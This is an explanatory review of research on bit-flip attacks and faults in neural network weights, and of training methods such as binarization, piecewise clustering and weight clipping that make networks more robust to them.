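# Training and fine-tuning neural networks for bit-flip robustness

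## How flipped bits damage a network and how robustness is measured

Bit-flip robustness is the ability of a neural network to keep working when some of the bits that store it change value. A trained network consists mostly of weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs and intermediate results, stored in memory as bits. Flipping one of these bits changes a weight, and every later prediction uses the changed weight until someone reloads the network. Some flips are accidental, but in a bit-flip attack, a person deliberately flips chosen bits to damage the network or redirect its behaviour.

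Engineers can protect the memory, for example with error-correcting codes or with checks that compare the weights against a saved signature. Robust training instead shapes the network's weights, during the original training or in later fine-tuning, so that a flip does less harm. Much of this research takes its attack and its robustness measures from two 2019 papers, which both showed how easily bit flips can break an ordinary image classifier.

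### How memory stores a weight

Two storage formats matter for the experiments. In the first, each weight is quantized, meaning it is stored as a small whole number, usually in 8 bits. The computer multiplies this number by a scale factor shared across a layer or part of one. Under two's complement, the usual convention, eight bits cover the whole numbers from −128 to 127. The top bit counts for −128 and the others for 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

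With a scale factor of 0.01, the integer 5, stored as 00000101, represents a weight of 0.05. If the most significant bit flips, the stored value becomes 10000101, which is −128 + 5 = −123, and the weight changes to −1.23. If the least significant bit flips, 5 becomes 4 and the weight falls to 0.04. Whatever the original weight, flipping the most significant bit changes it by 128 steps, and flipping the least significant bit changes it by one step.

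The step size is set by the scale factor, which in the common scheme is the magnitude of the layer's largest weight divided by 127. A layer whose largest weight is 1.27 therefore has a scale of 0.01. One unusually large weight increases the step size for the whole layer and makes every flip in it worse. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) points out that, for the same reason, flipping the same bit at the same position can do different damage in two models with the same architecture.

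The second format is the 32-bit floating-point number, which researchers usually use to train networks. It works like scientific notation in base two, with one bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent and 23 for the mantissa, the digits multiplied by the power of two. A weight of 0.002, for example, is 1.024 × 2^−9. Memory stores the exponent with 127 added, so −9 becomes 118, or 01110110 in binary. Flipping the top exponent bit turns 118 into 246, and the weight becomes 1.024 × 2^119, about 6.8 × 10^35. Pranto, Kim and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions* to show why the top exponent bits matter so much more than the others. Flips in the mantissa are mostly harmless. In *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) work through an example in which one such flip changes 0.15625 to 0.15625828.

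Hong and colleagues flipped bits one at a time in 19 image classifiers and measured the accuracy after each flip. In most of these networks, between 40 and 50 percent of the weights contained at least one bit whose flip alone reduced accuracy by more than a tenth. In the five networks where they broke the results down by direction, every damaging flip went from 0 to 1. Almost any weight smaller than 2 in magnitude has a 0 in its top exponent bit, so nearly every weight has a bit that could cause damage this way. The ReLU activation function, a common component that replaces negative results with zero, helps explain why only about half of the weights were vulnerable. A weight that becomes hugely negative often produces a hugely negative result, which ReLU sets to zero. When they swapped ReLU for a variant that lets negative values through, the share of vulnerable weights in a small digit-recognition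 network rose from 50 to 99 percent.

They found that flipping a single sign bit was harmless, since it changes a typical weight by at most 2. But Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, disrupted networks by flipping a handful of sign bits chosen together.

Quantization removes the astronomical jumps, because no flip can push an 8-bit weight outside the layer's range. In the digit-recognition experiments of Hong and colleagues, it cut the vulnerable share from about 50 percent to between 1 and 2 percent. But "8-bit" networks are rarely 8-bit throughout, because software usually keeps the biases (constants that a layer adds to its results) and some normalization weights at higher precision. Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, flipped single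 random bits in both the 8-bit and the higher-precision arrays. In ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier, a flip in a higher-precision array lowered accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points and noticeably altered a median of 54 percent of the network's intermediate results. For a flip in the 8-bit weights, the medians were 0 points and 1 percent. The 8-bit arrays hold up to 99.8 percent of the stored bits in their image classifiers, so accidental flips seldom hit the higher-precision arrays, but an attacker can target them. Robustness figures that cover only the 8-bit weights, such as those for language models in Liu and Chen's *Rotated Robustness* (2026), don't account for this weakness.

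### Random errors and chosen flips

Attackers usually flip bits in someone else's memory with Rowhammer, in which a program repeatedly activates certain rows of a memory chip until charge leaks from cells in neighbouring rows and some of their bits flip. The attack needs no physical access or administrator rights. *GPUHammer* (2025) extended it to graphics-card memory, and *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) obtained 72,000 to 377,000 flips per gigabyte of that memory with error correction switched off.

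Accidental faults follow a different pattern, which *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues, 2021) models as random bit errors. Every stored bit flips independently with the same probability, called the bit error rate. The researchers wanted to reduce energy use. A chip draws less power at a lower voltage, but below a certain point its memory cells begin to fail, and the error rate rises exponentially as the voltage drops further.

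Random faults typically involve far more flipped bits than deliberate attacks. ResNet-18 has about 93.5 million weight bits, so a bit error rate of 0.01 percent means about 9,350 flips. Attackers typically need a few dozen at most, because they choose which bits to flip. Hong and colleagues describe an intermediate case, the blind attacker, who can cause flips but can't control where they land. These flips affect the network as random errors would. Random errors can also hit a critical bit by chance, as they did in 26 of 500 trials that Liu and Chen ran on a small language model at a rate of 0.03 percent.

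Choosing which bits to flip is hard because an attacker can't try every combination of 13 bits out of 93.5 million. *Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) introduced progressive bit search, which is now the standard method. The attacker needs the weights and a small batch of inputs (256 images in the larger experiments), but not the correct labels, because the method uses the undamaged network's outputs as the reference.

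The search runs in rounds. In each round, the attacker first computes the loss, a number that grows as the outputs get worse, and its gradient with respect to every stored bit, which estimates how much the loss would change if that bit changed. For an 8-bit weight, a bit's gradient is the weight's gradient times the scale factor times the bit's place value, so the top bit's gradient is 128 times as large as the bottom bit's. In each layer, the attacker flips the bit with the largest gradient, runs the batch to measure the resulting loss, and restores the bit. After testing every layer, the attacker permanently flips the bit that raised the loss most. The next round starts from the damaged network with fresh gradients. The trial runs are necessary because a gradient describes the effect of very small changes, and flipping the top bit changes a weight by 128 steps.

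With this method, Rakin and colleagues flipped 13 of the 93 million bits in an 8-bit ResNet-18. Its accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, fell from about 70 percent to 0.1 percent, the same as random guessing. As a control, they flipped 100 random bits in the same network, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. In the floating-point version, flipping the top exponent bit of one randomly chosen weight was enough to break the network. Because breaking a floating-point network requires no search, they and most of their successors attack quantized weights.

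Size did not protect the networks. ResNet-50, with more than twice as many weights, was broken by 11 flips, and AlexNet, an older and much larger network, by 17 of its 489 million bits. These figures are medians of five runs, each with a different random batch of images, and results can vary widely between runs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, one 8-bit network needed 8, 9, 12, 13 and 31 flips in its five runs. A difference of a few flips between two networks may therefore be due only to which images the attacker happened to draw.

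So few flips suffice partly because an error grows as it passes through the layers. When Rakin and colleagues flipped 20 bits in the first layer of VGG-16, another image classifier, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 10 percent, the level of guessing. Twenty flips in the last layer left it at 85 percent. They did not generalize this result to all networks, because in ResNets, where shortcut connections carry signals past layers, the search spread its flips fairly evenly across layers.

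All these attacks are untargeted, meaning that they lower overall accuracy regardless of which mistakes the network makes. A targeted attack forces chosen wrong outputs. In *T-BFA*, Rakin, He and colleagues (2020) kept the round-by-round search but replaced the loss with one that rewards a particular error. With 27 flips in ResNet-18, they made the network label every picture of a hen as a goose and left overall accuracy at 59.35 percent. An operator who watched only overall accuracy would notice a decline but could easily miss its purpose. A defence can also hold up well against one kind of attack while remaining untested against the other.

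### Three measures of robustness

The experiments on robust training report their results in three ways.

The flip count is the number of flips that a stated attack needs to reach a stated level of damage. Counts with different stopping points are not comparable. Rakin and colleagues stopped when accuracy fell below 0.2 percent on ImageNet or 11 percent on CIFAR-10, whereas Liu and Chen, working with language models, stopped when perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, passed 100. The count is also only an upper limit on the flips an attacker needs, because progressive bit search picks the best single flip in each round and may miss a smaller set of bits that would do the same damage. A better search can lower the count without any change in the network, and Stutz and colleagues report that their own gradient-based attack was more effective than progressive bit search.

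Robust test error is the share of test examples that a network misclassifies when its weights contain bit errors. For random errors, researchers inject many different error patterns at one bit error rate and average the results. Networks with similar ordinary test error can differ greatly on this measure. Stutz and colleagues trained 8-bit networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in whether they used one scale factor for the whole network or a separate one for each layer. Without bit errors, the test error was 4.63 percent with the single scale and 4.36 percent with per-layer scales. At a bit error rate of 0.05 percent, the robust test error was 86 percent with the single scale and 5.5 percent with per-layer scales. A single scale has to cover the largest weight in the network, so a top-bit flip in a layer of small weights produces a value far outside that layer's normal range.

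The third measure is the share of erratic parameters in a network. Pranto and colleagues use this term for weights in which one flipped bit causes a relative accuracy drop above 10 percent. Hong and colleagues define the relative accuracy drop as the accuracy lost divided by the original accuracy, so a network that is right 76 percent of the time would have to fall below about 68.5 percent. Measuring the share takes a long time because every bit needs a new accuracy test. Hong and colleagues estimated 942 days for VGG-16 on ImageNet. For large networks they therefore tested only the top exponent bit in a random sample of 20,000 weights, which makes their figures conservative estimates.

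These measures can give different results because they depend on different features of the network. If all the network's bits are ranked by the damage each does when flipped alone, robust test error mostly reflects the broad middle of the ranking, unless the worst bits are so common that random errors often hit them. The erratic share depends on how many weights have a bit whose damage exceeds a fixed threshold. The flip count depends on a few bits near the top of the ranking and on how their effects combine, which can't be measured by flipping one bit at a time.

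The clearest example is the 8-bit ResNet-18 of 2019, in which 100 random flips barely changed accuracy but 13 chosen ones destroyed it. Even an erratic share of 1 percent would mean that a single flip could do serious damage at more than 100,000 of its 11.7 million weights. Floating-point networks are vulnerable to both random and chosen flips. Hong and colleagues put the chance that one random flip in VGG-16 does serious damage at 1.32 percent or more. If the flips are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 does so is about three in four.

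Robust training can change the measures by very different amounts. When Pranto and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 for a flatter loss surface, the number of flips that progressive bit search needed to break it rose from 11 to 29. The erratic share, the percentage of weights with a bit that could do serious damage alone, fell only from 43.35 to 36.59 percent. Some of the gap comes from the storage format. The flip counts follow the settings of the 2019 attack, which worked on 8-bit weights, while the erratic share comes from flipping the top exponent bits of floating-point weights. The two measures therefore describe the same trained network stored in different formats, and they are not interchangeable.

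### What training can change

If a flip changes one weight by an amount d, the loss changes by roughly g × d + ½ × h × d², where g is the gradient of the loss at that weight and h is its curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes. For an 8-bit weight, d is the scale factor times the place value of the flipped bit. The binary format fixes the place value, but training can influence the scale factor, the gradient and the curvature, because all three depend on the weights it produces.

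Shrinking all the weights together does not in itself make a network more robust. If every weight in the earlier example is halved, the scale factor drops from 0.01 to 0.005 and a top-bit flip moves a weight by 0.64 instead of 1.28, but the other weights are also half as large. Stutz and colleagues point out that such scaling usually leaves a network's decisions unchanged and does not change the relative size of the errors. The relative size depends on how large the largest weight is compared with a typical one. In a layer whose largest weight is 1.27 and whose typical weight is 0.05, a top-bit flip is about 26 times the size of a typical weight. If the largest weight falls to 0.127 while the typical one stays at 0.05, the same flip is less than three times as large as a typical weight. Training can also make the network rely on more weights, so that losing any one of them matters less.

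The gradient and curvature are those of the loss surface, which is the training loss as a function of the weights. Where the surface is flat, small changes to the weights barely alter the loss. Flatness does not necessarily help against bit flips, because the approximation holds only for small d. It may hold for a flip in the lower bits of a quantized weight, but it is doubtful for a flip in the top bit and does not apply when a flip changes a weight to 10^35.

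Training cannot control whether a memory cell flips. Abumandour and colleagues note that the positions of the weak cells, and the direction in which each tends to flip, depend on the individual memory chip. Fine-tuning can change the bits stored in those cells, but not the storage format or the number of high-precision biases. A cell that flips only from 0 to 1 has no effect on a weight that already has a 1 there, so new weight values may, by chance, make one weak cell harmless and another harmful.

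## Binarization-aware training and piecewise clustering

One large weight makes every flip in its layer worse, so one remedy is to give all the weights in a layer the same magnitude. In *Defending and Harnessing the Bit-Flip Based Adversarial Weight Attack*, He, Rakin and colleagues (2020) used this idea for one of the earliest training defences against bit flips chosen by an attacker. They trained some networks with one-bit weights, which they call binarization-aware training. In others they kept multi-bit weights and added piecewise clustering, a penalty that pulls each layer's weights into two groups.

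Both methods came from studying which weights progressive bit search attacks. Zhezhi He's dissertation, *Efficient and Secure Deep Learning Inference System* (2020), which covers the same study at greater length, compares attacked weights before and after each flip. The search tended to pick weights close to zero and make them very large. In a typical case from a sample ResNet-18 log on the code page, elliothe's *Bit-Flips Attack and Defense*, the attack's second flip changed a stored weight from −1 to 127, and ImageNet accuracy fell from 67.5 to 59.8 percent.

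The researchers concluded that near-zero weights are especially vulnerable. But part of the pattern may reflect how common these weights are, since most weights in an ordinary layer lie near zero and flipping the top bit of any weight changes it by the same amount.

### Training with one-bit weights

Gradient descent works through small adjustments, and a weight that can take only two values has no room for them. Binarization-aware training therefore keeps an ordinary full-precision weight behind every binary one. Each training step runs as follows:

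1. For each layer, the computer averages the magnitudes of the full-precision weights. This average, α, is the layer's scale.
2. It replaces every positive weight with +α and every negative weight with −α, and runs a batch of training images through the network with these values.
3. It computes the loss and the gradient of the loss with respect to each binary weight.
4. It uses that gradient to adjust the full-precision weight. The next step takes the signs afresh.

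The binary weight is w_b = α × sgn(w), where w is the full-precision weight and sgn(w) is +1 or −1 according to its sign. Training needs an approximate gradient because the sign function is flat except for a jump at zero, so its true gradient is zero almost everywhere and would block all learning. The usual workaround, the straight-through estimator, uses the gradient with respect to w_b as the gradient with respect to w.

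Suppose a layer has the full-precision weights 0.30, −0.10, 0.02 and −0.18. Their average magnitude is 0.15, so the network computes with 0.15, −0.15, 0.15 and −0.15. If the gradient at the third weight is 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.1, the full-precision value drops from 0.02 to −0.03, and the binary weight is negative in the next pass. The same update to the first weight would lower it to 0.25 without changing its sign.

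After training, the full-precision weights are no longer needed, and memory holds only one bit per weight and one scale per layer. Flipping a weight's bit can only turn α into −α or the reverse, so the change is always 2α, or twice the size of a typical weight. In the earlier example of an 8-bit layer with one large outlier, the change was about 26 times the size of a typical weight.

The difference matters because each neuron adds up many terms. In the widest layers of ResNet-20, a small image classifier, a neuron sums 576 products of a weight and an input. If all the inputs are equally large, flipping one binary weight changes the sum by about 0.35 percent of the combined size of its terms. An 8-bit flip 26 times the size of a typical weight would change it by about 4.5 percent. The limit applies only to each flip, so many binary flips can still add up to a large error. It also does not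 cover the scales, since progressive bit search attacks only the weight bits in these experiments.

The dissertation's second explanation for the method's success is that bits also flip throughout training. Whenever an update pushes a full-precision weight across zero, the corresponding bit flips. In a binarized ResNet-20, each update flipped around 300 bits even at a learning rate of 0.001. These flips differ from an attacker's because the updates are meant to lower the loss. Training on the attacker's flips did not help in the same study.

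Another comparison fits the weight-size explanation better. The researchers trained an 8-bit ResNet-20 with a lasso penalty, which shrinks most weights almost to zero, and the attack then needed only 6.8 flips on average, compared with 28 for the ordinary network. They reason that the network depended more on the few remaining large weights. Leaving only a few large weights also widens the gap between the largest weight and a typical one.

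### The piecewise clustering penalty

Binarization costs accuracy because it leaves each weight so little freedom. Piecewise clustering keeps the multi-bit format and adds a penalty for spread. Training minimizes

L + λ × Σ_l ( ‖W_l⁺ − E(W_l⁺)‖₂ + ‖W_l⁻ − E(W_l⁻)‖₂ )

Here L is the ordinary training loss, l runs over the layers, and W_l⁺ and W_l⁻ are the lists of positive and negative weights in layer l. E is the average of a list, which the formula subtracts from each weight in that list. The double bars with the subscript 2 denote the Euclidean norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The coefficient λ sets how strongly the penalty counts relative to the ordinary loss.

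For example, suppose a layer has the weights 0.01, 0.07, 0.09, 0.15, −0.02 and −0.10. The four positive weights average 0.08 and differ from that average by −0.07, −0.01, 0.01 and 0.07. The squares of these differences add up to 0.01, so their norm is 0.1. The two negative weights average −0.06 and each differ from that average by 0.04, which gives a norm of about 0.057. The layer's penalty is the sum of the two norms, 0.157, multiplied by λ. With λ at 0.001, the setting on the code page, the penalty adds 0.000157 to the loss.

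He describes the penalty as a variant of group lasso, which adds up unsquared norms, so the calculation uses unsquared norms too. With squared norms, the penalty for the same layer would be 0.0132. Either way, the penalty pulls each weight towards the average of its group, and the pull grows with the weight's distance from that average. It pulls the 0.15 weight down and the 0.01 weight up with equal strength, whereas a lasso penalty would push the 0.01 weight towards zero.

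If the penalty succeeded completely, the positive weights would all equal 0.08 and the negative ones −0.06. The average magnitude would stay at about 0.073, but the largest weight would drop from 0.15 to 0.08. A top-bit flip in an 8-bit version of the layer would then move a weight by 0.081, or 1.1 times the average magnitude, compared with 2.1 times before. A single flip would therefore disturb a perfectly clustered 8-bit layer less than a binarized one, where the ratio is 2.

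Weights in real layers start with a much wider spread, and training has to balance the penalty against the ordinary loss, which is usually lower with a range of weight sizes. In the layer plotted in the dissertation, the trained weights formed two clusters around the averages, but each cluster still had some spread.

### The gains of 19.3 and 480.1 times

The researchers tested both methods on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20 and the larger VGG-11. They trained every network with its quantized weights in use, then attacked it five times with progressive bit search, using 256 training images and the usual stopping point of 11 percent accuracy. The averages from He's dissertation are:

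| Network | Weights | Accuracy before attack | Mean flip count |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 8-bit | 91.84% | 28 |
| ResNet-20 | 8-bit, clustered (λ = 0.001) | 90.02% | 58.8 |
| ResNet-20 | Binary | 88.36% | 541.2 |
| VGG-11 | 8-bit | 90.01% | 16.4 |
| VGG-11 | 8-bit, clustered (λ = 0.0005) | 89.05% | 29.8 |
| VGG-11 | Binary | 88.00% | 7,874 |

He and colleagues report their largest gains from binarization, which multiplied the number of bit flips an attack needs by 19.3 in ResNet-20 and 480.1 in VGG-11. It lowered accuracy by 3.5 percentage points in ResNet-20 and 2 points in VGG-11. Clustering multiplied the number of flips by 2.1 in ResNet-20 and 1.8 in VGG-11, and lowered accuracy by 1.8 and 1 points, respectively.

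Clustering was also less dependable. Raising λ to 0.005 in the 8-bit ResNet-20 reduced accuracy to 85.58 percent and the flip count to 43.5, both worse than in the binarized network. In a 6-bit VGG-11, clustering with λ at 0.0005 lowered the flip count from 20.6 to 11.4. The code page warns against combining the two methods, and a binarized layer has no spread for the clustering penalty to remove.

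Reducing weights from 8 bits to 6 or 4 helped only modestly. Ordinary 8-bit, 6-bit and 4-bit versions of ResNet-20 needed 28, 29.3 and 40.8 flips, and those of VGG-11 needed 16.4, 20.6 and 49.3. This is probably because flipping the top bit of a 4-bit weight still changes it by slightly more than the largest weight magnitude in the layer, as it does with 8 bits. In a 4-bit layer, one step is that magnitude divided by 7, and the top bit is worth 8 steps. With binarization, the size of the change depends on the average weight magnitude instead.

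The reported gain for VGG-11 is about 25 times the gain for ResNet-20. The ordinary VGG-11 took fewer flips to break than the ordinary ResNet-20, which accounts for a factor of 1.7. The rest comes from the binarized networks, where VGG-11 needed 14.5 times as many flips as ResNet-20. The dissertation suggests network size as the main reason. VGG-11 has nearly 10 million weights and ResNet-20 about 270,000, so a binarized VGG-11 spreads its computation over far more weights. Relative to its size, however, the binarized VGG-11 was weaker, since the attacker flipped about 0.08 percent of its weights, compared with 0.2 percent in ResNet-20.

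Increasing a network's size improves robustness much less for 8-bit networks. In *RA-BNN*, Rakin, Yang and colleagues (2025) made the layers of an 8-bit ResNet-20 four times as wide, and the number of flips needed to break it rose only from 28 to 36. Larger size does not guarantee a large gain for binarized networks either. The same researchers found that VGG-Small, a relative of VGG-11 with about 4.7 million weights, broke after 34 flips with 8-bit weights and 48 with binary weights. Their ResNet-20 with binary weights broke after 89 flips, far fewer than the 541.2 reported in 2020, although the two research teams overlap.

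Part of the discrepancy comes from reporting, since the later paper gives the most successful of three attacks and the earlier one gives an average of five. This cannot account for much of it, because the standard deviation across the five attacks in 2020 was about 50 flips for ResNet-20 and 432 for VGG-11. Choosing the best of several similar runs would not bring 541 flips down to 89, or 7,874 down to anything near 48. The later experiments also used a different training recipe, which rotates the weights before binarizing them, and tested VGG-Small instead of VGG-11, but neither paper isolates the cause.

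The baselines also vary. Elsewhere in the dissertation, where the 8-bit networks were quantized only after training, ResNet-20 needed 11.2 flips and VGG-11 needed 56.6. Against those baselines, binarization would have multiplied the number of flips needed by 48 in ResNet-20 and 139 in VGG-11. The evidence supports an advantage for binary weights against progressive bit search, but the figure of 480 comes from one network, one baseline and one attack.

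### Targeted attacks and RA-BNN

A stronger attack shrinks the advantage considerably. In *T-BFA*, Rakin and colleagues attacked ordinary 8-bit, clustered and binarized versions of ResNet-20 with three aims. The broadest attack forced every image into one class chosen by the attacker. It took an average of 5.2 flips on the 8-bit network, 5.6 on the clustered one and 35.5 on the binarized one.

This targeted attack also lowers overall accuracy to 10 percent, as the untargeted attack does, but it needs only about 36 flips on a binarized ResNet-20 instead of 541. Under this attack, binarization multiplies the number of flips needed by less than seven. The untargeted search seems to reach the same result less directly. The dissertation notes that as the untargeted attack proceeds, the damaged network comes to assign almost all images to one class. The targeted attack picks that class at the start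 and selects every flip to push images into it.

The other two attacks redirected only one class of images. The first ignored the effect on other images and needed 4.4 flips on the 8-bit network, 3 on the clustered network and 17 on the binarized network. The second also tried to preserve accuracy on the other classes and needed 3.6, 8.6 and 16 flips, respectively. On the binarized network, the second attack redirected 98.4 percent of the chosen images and left accuracy on the other classes at about 73 percent. The network had been 88.24 percent accurate before the attack.

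Most of the flips in these attacks were in the final layer, which turns the network's internal results into class scores. Protecting that layer completely increased the number of flips needed by fewer than 30, because the attacker could cause the same errors by flipping bits in earlier layers.

A 2-bit ResNet-20 resisted the attacks about as well as the binarized one. The attack that forces every image into one class took 37.6 flips, and the stealthy attack on a single class took 19.6, though the researchers tried only one choice of classes. The 2-bit network's accuracy before the attack was 90.3 percent, two points higher than the binarized network's. With the scale factor used in these experiments, a 2-bit weight can be only zero or plus or minus the layer's largest weight. All nonzero weights in a layer therefore have the same magnitude, as in a binarized layer, which may explain the similar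 result.

The evidence on clustering is mixed. *Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits* (2021) reports that, on 8-bit ResNets, clustering raised the number of bit flips used by every targeted attack on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and raised it more than enlarging the network did. One of those attacks succeeded on only 52.3 percent of its CIFAR-10 targets. Against untargeted attacks, the protection depends on how the attacker searches for bits to flip. *ZeBRA* (2021) introduced an attack that needs no real data and that broke a clustered ResNet-20 with fewer flips on average than progressive bit search did.

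In *RA-BNN*, Rakin and colleagues binarized the activations, the intermediate results that pass from layer to layer, as well as the weights. This raised the number of flips needed to break ResNet-20 from 89 to 1,080 but cut its accuracy before the attack to 82.33 percent. To recover the lost accuracy, they let training widen each layer where extra channels helped, then fixed the new structure and retrained the weights. The enlarged ResNet-20 reached 90.18 percent and broke after 1,150 flips. An enlarged VGG-Small fell only from 91.75 to 80.39 percent after 5,000 untargeted flips, the most the researchers allowed. On ImageNet, an enlarged ResNet-18 fell from 60.9 to 37.1 percent after 5,000 flips. This enlarged network took up less memory than the 8-bit version but was 8 points less accurate before any attack. Against the attack that forces every image into one class, the enlarged VGG-Small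 still had 70.47 percent accuracy after 5,000 flips, while a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 broke after 4,230. The researchers did not test the stealthy attack on a single class.

These counts may also overstate the protection, because both attacks use gradients to choose bits, and binary activations pass on very little gradient. By the end of training, the approximation of the sign function used in *RA-BNN* has a slope of zero for any input larger than about 0.14 in magnitude. An attack that uses the same approximation loses most of the information about which early-layer bits matter. An attack that tests flips directly, or uses a smoother approximation, might need far fewer flips.

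## Weight clipping and training with random bit errors

Binarization and piecewise clustering even out a layer's weights by pulling them towards one or two magnitudes. Weight clipping is simpler and keeps every weight within a fixed limit throughout training. Stutz and colleagues introduced it as a defence against random bit errors and combined it with random bit error training, which flips random bits so that the network learns to work despite the errors.

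The researchers estimate that a network that tolerates a bit error rate of 1 percent would let a low-voltage chip's memory use about 30 percent less energy. Most of their experiments use SimpleNet, an image classifier with 5.5 million weights, on CIFAR-10. At 8 bits each, the weights take up 44 million bits, so a 1 percent error rate flips about 440,000 of them. About 55,000 of those flips hit a most significant bit, and about one weight in 13 changes. The researchers tested every network on the same 50 random error patterns.

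### Rounding and integer format

Some of the improvement came from changes to quantization, the conversion of weights into integers. With ordinary 8-bit quantization and one scale per layer, the test error was 4.36 percent without bit errors and 72.65 percent at a bit error rate of 1 percent. Three changes to the quantization reduced the test error at that bit error rate to 32.05 percent and left the test error without bit errors almost unchanged, at 4.32 percent.

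Fitting the integer range to the layer's lowest and highest weights, instead of using a range symmetric around zero, makes the steps smaller, but on its own it increased the robust test error to 76.72 percent. Storing the result as an unsigned integer from 0 to 255, instead of a signed one, reduced the error to 54.57 percent. Rounding to the nearest integer, instead of dropping the fraction, reduced it further to 32.05 percent.

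The paper attributes the effect of the integer format to the sign bit. When the range is not centred on zero, the sign of the stored integer no longer matches the sign of the weight, so a flipped sign bit has no sensible meaning. This can't be the whole explanation, because flipping the top bit moves a weight by 128 steps in either format. Some of the difference may also be due to chance, since the reported spread measures variation across the 50 error patterns, not across repeated training runs.

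Rounding matters most at low precision. Many programs truncate numbers, converting 4.9 to 4, and a network trained with quantized weights learns to compensate for the lost fractions. At 4 bits, where the steps are about 18 times as large as at 8 bits, rounding reduced the average error in the weights by about 67 percent. Clipped 4-bit networks with and without rounding differed by half a percentage point in normal test error. The network without rounding had a normal test error of 5.81 percent, but its accuracy fell to chance when 0.01 percent of its bits flipped. With rounding, the robust test error at that rate was 5.49 percent.

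All the clipped networks below use the improved conversion, which the researchers call robust quantization.

### Why clipping helps

At each training step, weight clipping resets any weight beyond the limit to the limit. With a limit of 0.1, a weight of 0.37 becomes 0.1 and a weight of −0.02 stays the same. Normalization layers, which standardize the results passed between layers, need an adjustment because their scale parameters normally start at 1, above this limit. The researchers therefore store and clip each scale parameter's difference from 1.

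Clipping weights to a limit of 0.1 reduced the robust test error at a 1 percent bit error rate from 32.05 to 8.93 percent. Smaller weights alone can't explain this, since the errors would shrink in proportion to the weights. Stutz and colleagues' explanation depends on the training loss.

A classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. If there are ten classes and the nine wrong ones have equal scores, that probability is

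e^g / (e^g + 9)

where g is the gap between the correct score and the others. A gap of 4.4 gives a probability of 90 percent, 6.8 gives 99 percent and 9.1 gives 99.9 percent. The loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so training keeps pushing the scores apart.

Clipping forces a network to widen the gap by using many weights together instead of enlarging a few. Suppose a neuron has ten inputs, all equal to 1, and needs to output 1. Without a limit, it can use one weight of 1 and nine of 0. Under symmetric 8-bit quantization, a top-bit flip in any of the ten weights then changes the output by about 1, which is as large as the signal. With a limit of 0.1, all ten weights have to be 0.1, and a top-bit flip changes the output by only about 0.1.

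Measurements of the trained networks fit this explanation. At a 1 percent bit error rate, the ratio of average squared weight error to average squared weight was 1.17 in an unclipped network and 0.59 in one with weights clipped at 0.1. Clipped networks also had fewer weights at zero and more near the clipping limit.

Bit errors also reduced confidence, meaning the average probability of the predicted class, far less in the clipped network. Without bit errors, both networks separated the classes about equally well, with confidence of 97.4 percent in the unclipped network and 95.9 percent in the one with a limit of 0.05. At a 1 percent error rate, confidence dropped to 78.4 percent in the unclipped network but only to 94.7 percent in the clipped one.

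To test whether the smaller weight range was itself protective, the researchers rescaled trained networks. Rescaling does not change these networks' predictions, because their normalization layers cancel any constant factor applied to the preceding weights. When the researchers enlarged a clipped network's weights until the largest matched that of an unclipped network, its robust test error rose only from 8.93 to 9.20 percent. Shrinking an unclipped network's weights to the clipped range raised its robust test error from 32.05 to 88.71 percent. Rescaling alone should not cause this increase, and the researchers do not explain it.

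### The label-smoothing test

If clipping works because the loss rewards large gaps, it should work less well with a loss that does not. Stutz and colleagues tested this with label smoothing, which lowers the training target for the correct class from 100 to 90 percent and divides the other 10 percent among the wrong classes. The loss is then lowest at a gap of about 4.4 and rises if the gap widens further.

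With a weight limit of 0.15, label smoothing raised the robust test error at a 1 percent bit error rate from 13.08 to 29.40 percent, almost as high as the unclipped network's 32.05 percent. The test error without bit errors rose only from 4.42 to 4.67 percent.

Label smoothing raised the robust test error much less when the weight limit was tighter. The error rose from 18.00 to 32.49 percent at a limit of 0.2, from 8.93 to 10.59 percent at 0.1, and from 7.18 to 7.30 percent at 0.05. Perhaps the limit of 0.05 is so tight that the network needs many weights to produce even a gap of 4.4.

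Label smoothing also narrows the gap between the class scores, so a smaller disturbance is enough to give a wrong class the highest score, whether or not the weights are redundant. The test result is therefore stronger evidence that large gaps matter than that redundancy does. The confidence figures are better evidence for redundancy, because the clipped and unclipped networks in that comparison started with similar confidence.

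Other common regularization methods were less effective than weight clipping. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights during training, raised the robust test error from 32.05 to 37.58 percent. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, reduced it only to 26.92 percent.

### Choosing the limit

A tighter clipping limit protects better up to a point. With a limit of 0.05, the robust test error at a 1 percent bit error rate was 7.18 percent, and the test error without bit errors rose to 5.44 percent. With a limit of 0.025, the network could no longer reach high confidence, and these errors rose to 8.18 and 7.10 percent.

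A single limit for the whole network also affects layers unequally. In SimpleNet, a few layers, including the first and the last, have much larger weights than the others, so a limit that restrains most layers is very tight for these few. Per-layer clipping starts from a trained, unclipped network and divides each layer's largest weight by the largest in the network. The layer's limit is the overall limit multiplied by this ratio or by 0.2, whichever is larger. With an overall limit of 0.25, a layer whose largest weight is half the network's maximum gets a limit of 0.125, and no layer gets less than 0.05. With an overall limit of 0.2, per-layer clipping achieved a robust test error of 6.48 percent and an ordinary test error of 4.84 percent, both lower than with a single limit of 0.05.

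In *LEAN*, Rahaman and Bhunia (2026) achieved a similar effect without training from scratch. They fine-tuned trained networks for ten passes over the training data, adding a penalty on the part of each weight's magnitude that exceeds the 99th percentile of its layer. In an 8-bit ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this roughly halved the average size of a top-bit flip and left accuracy at 95.1 percent. For the 100 most damaging single sign-bit flips they found, the average increase in the loss fell from 0.031 to 0.012.

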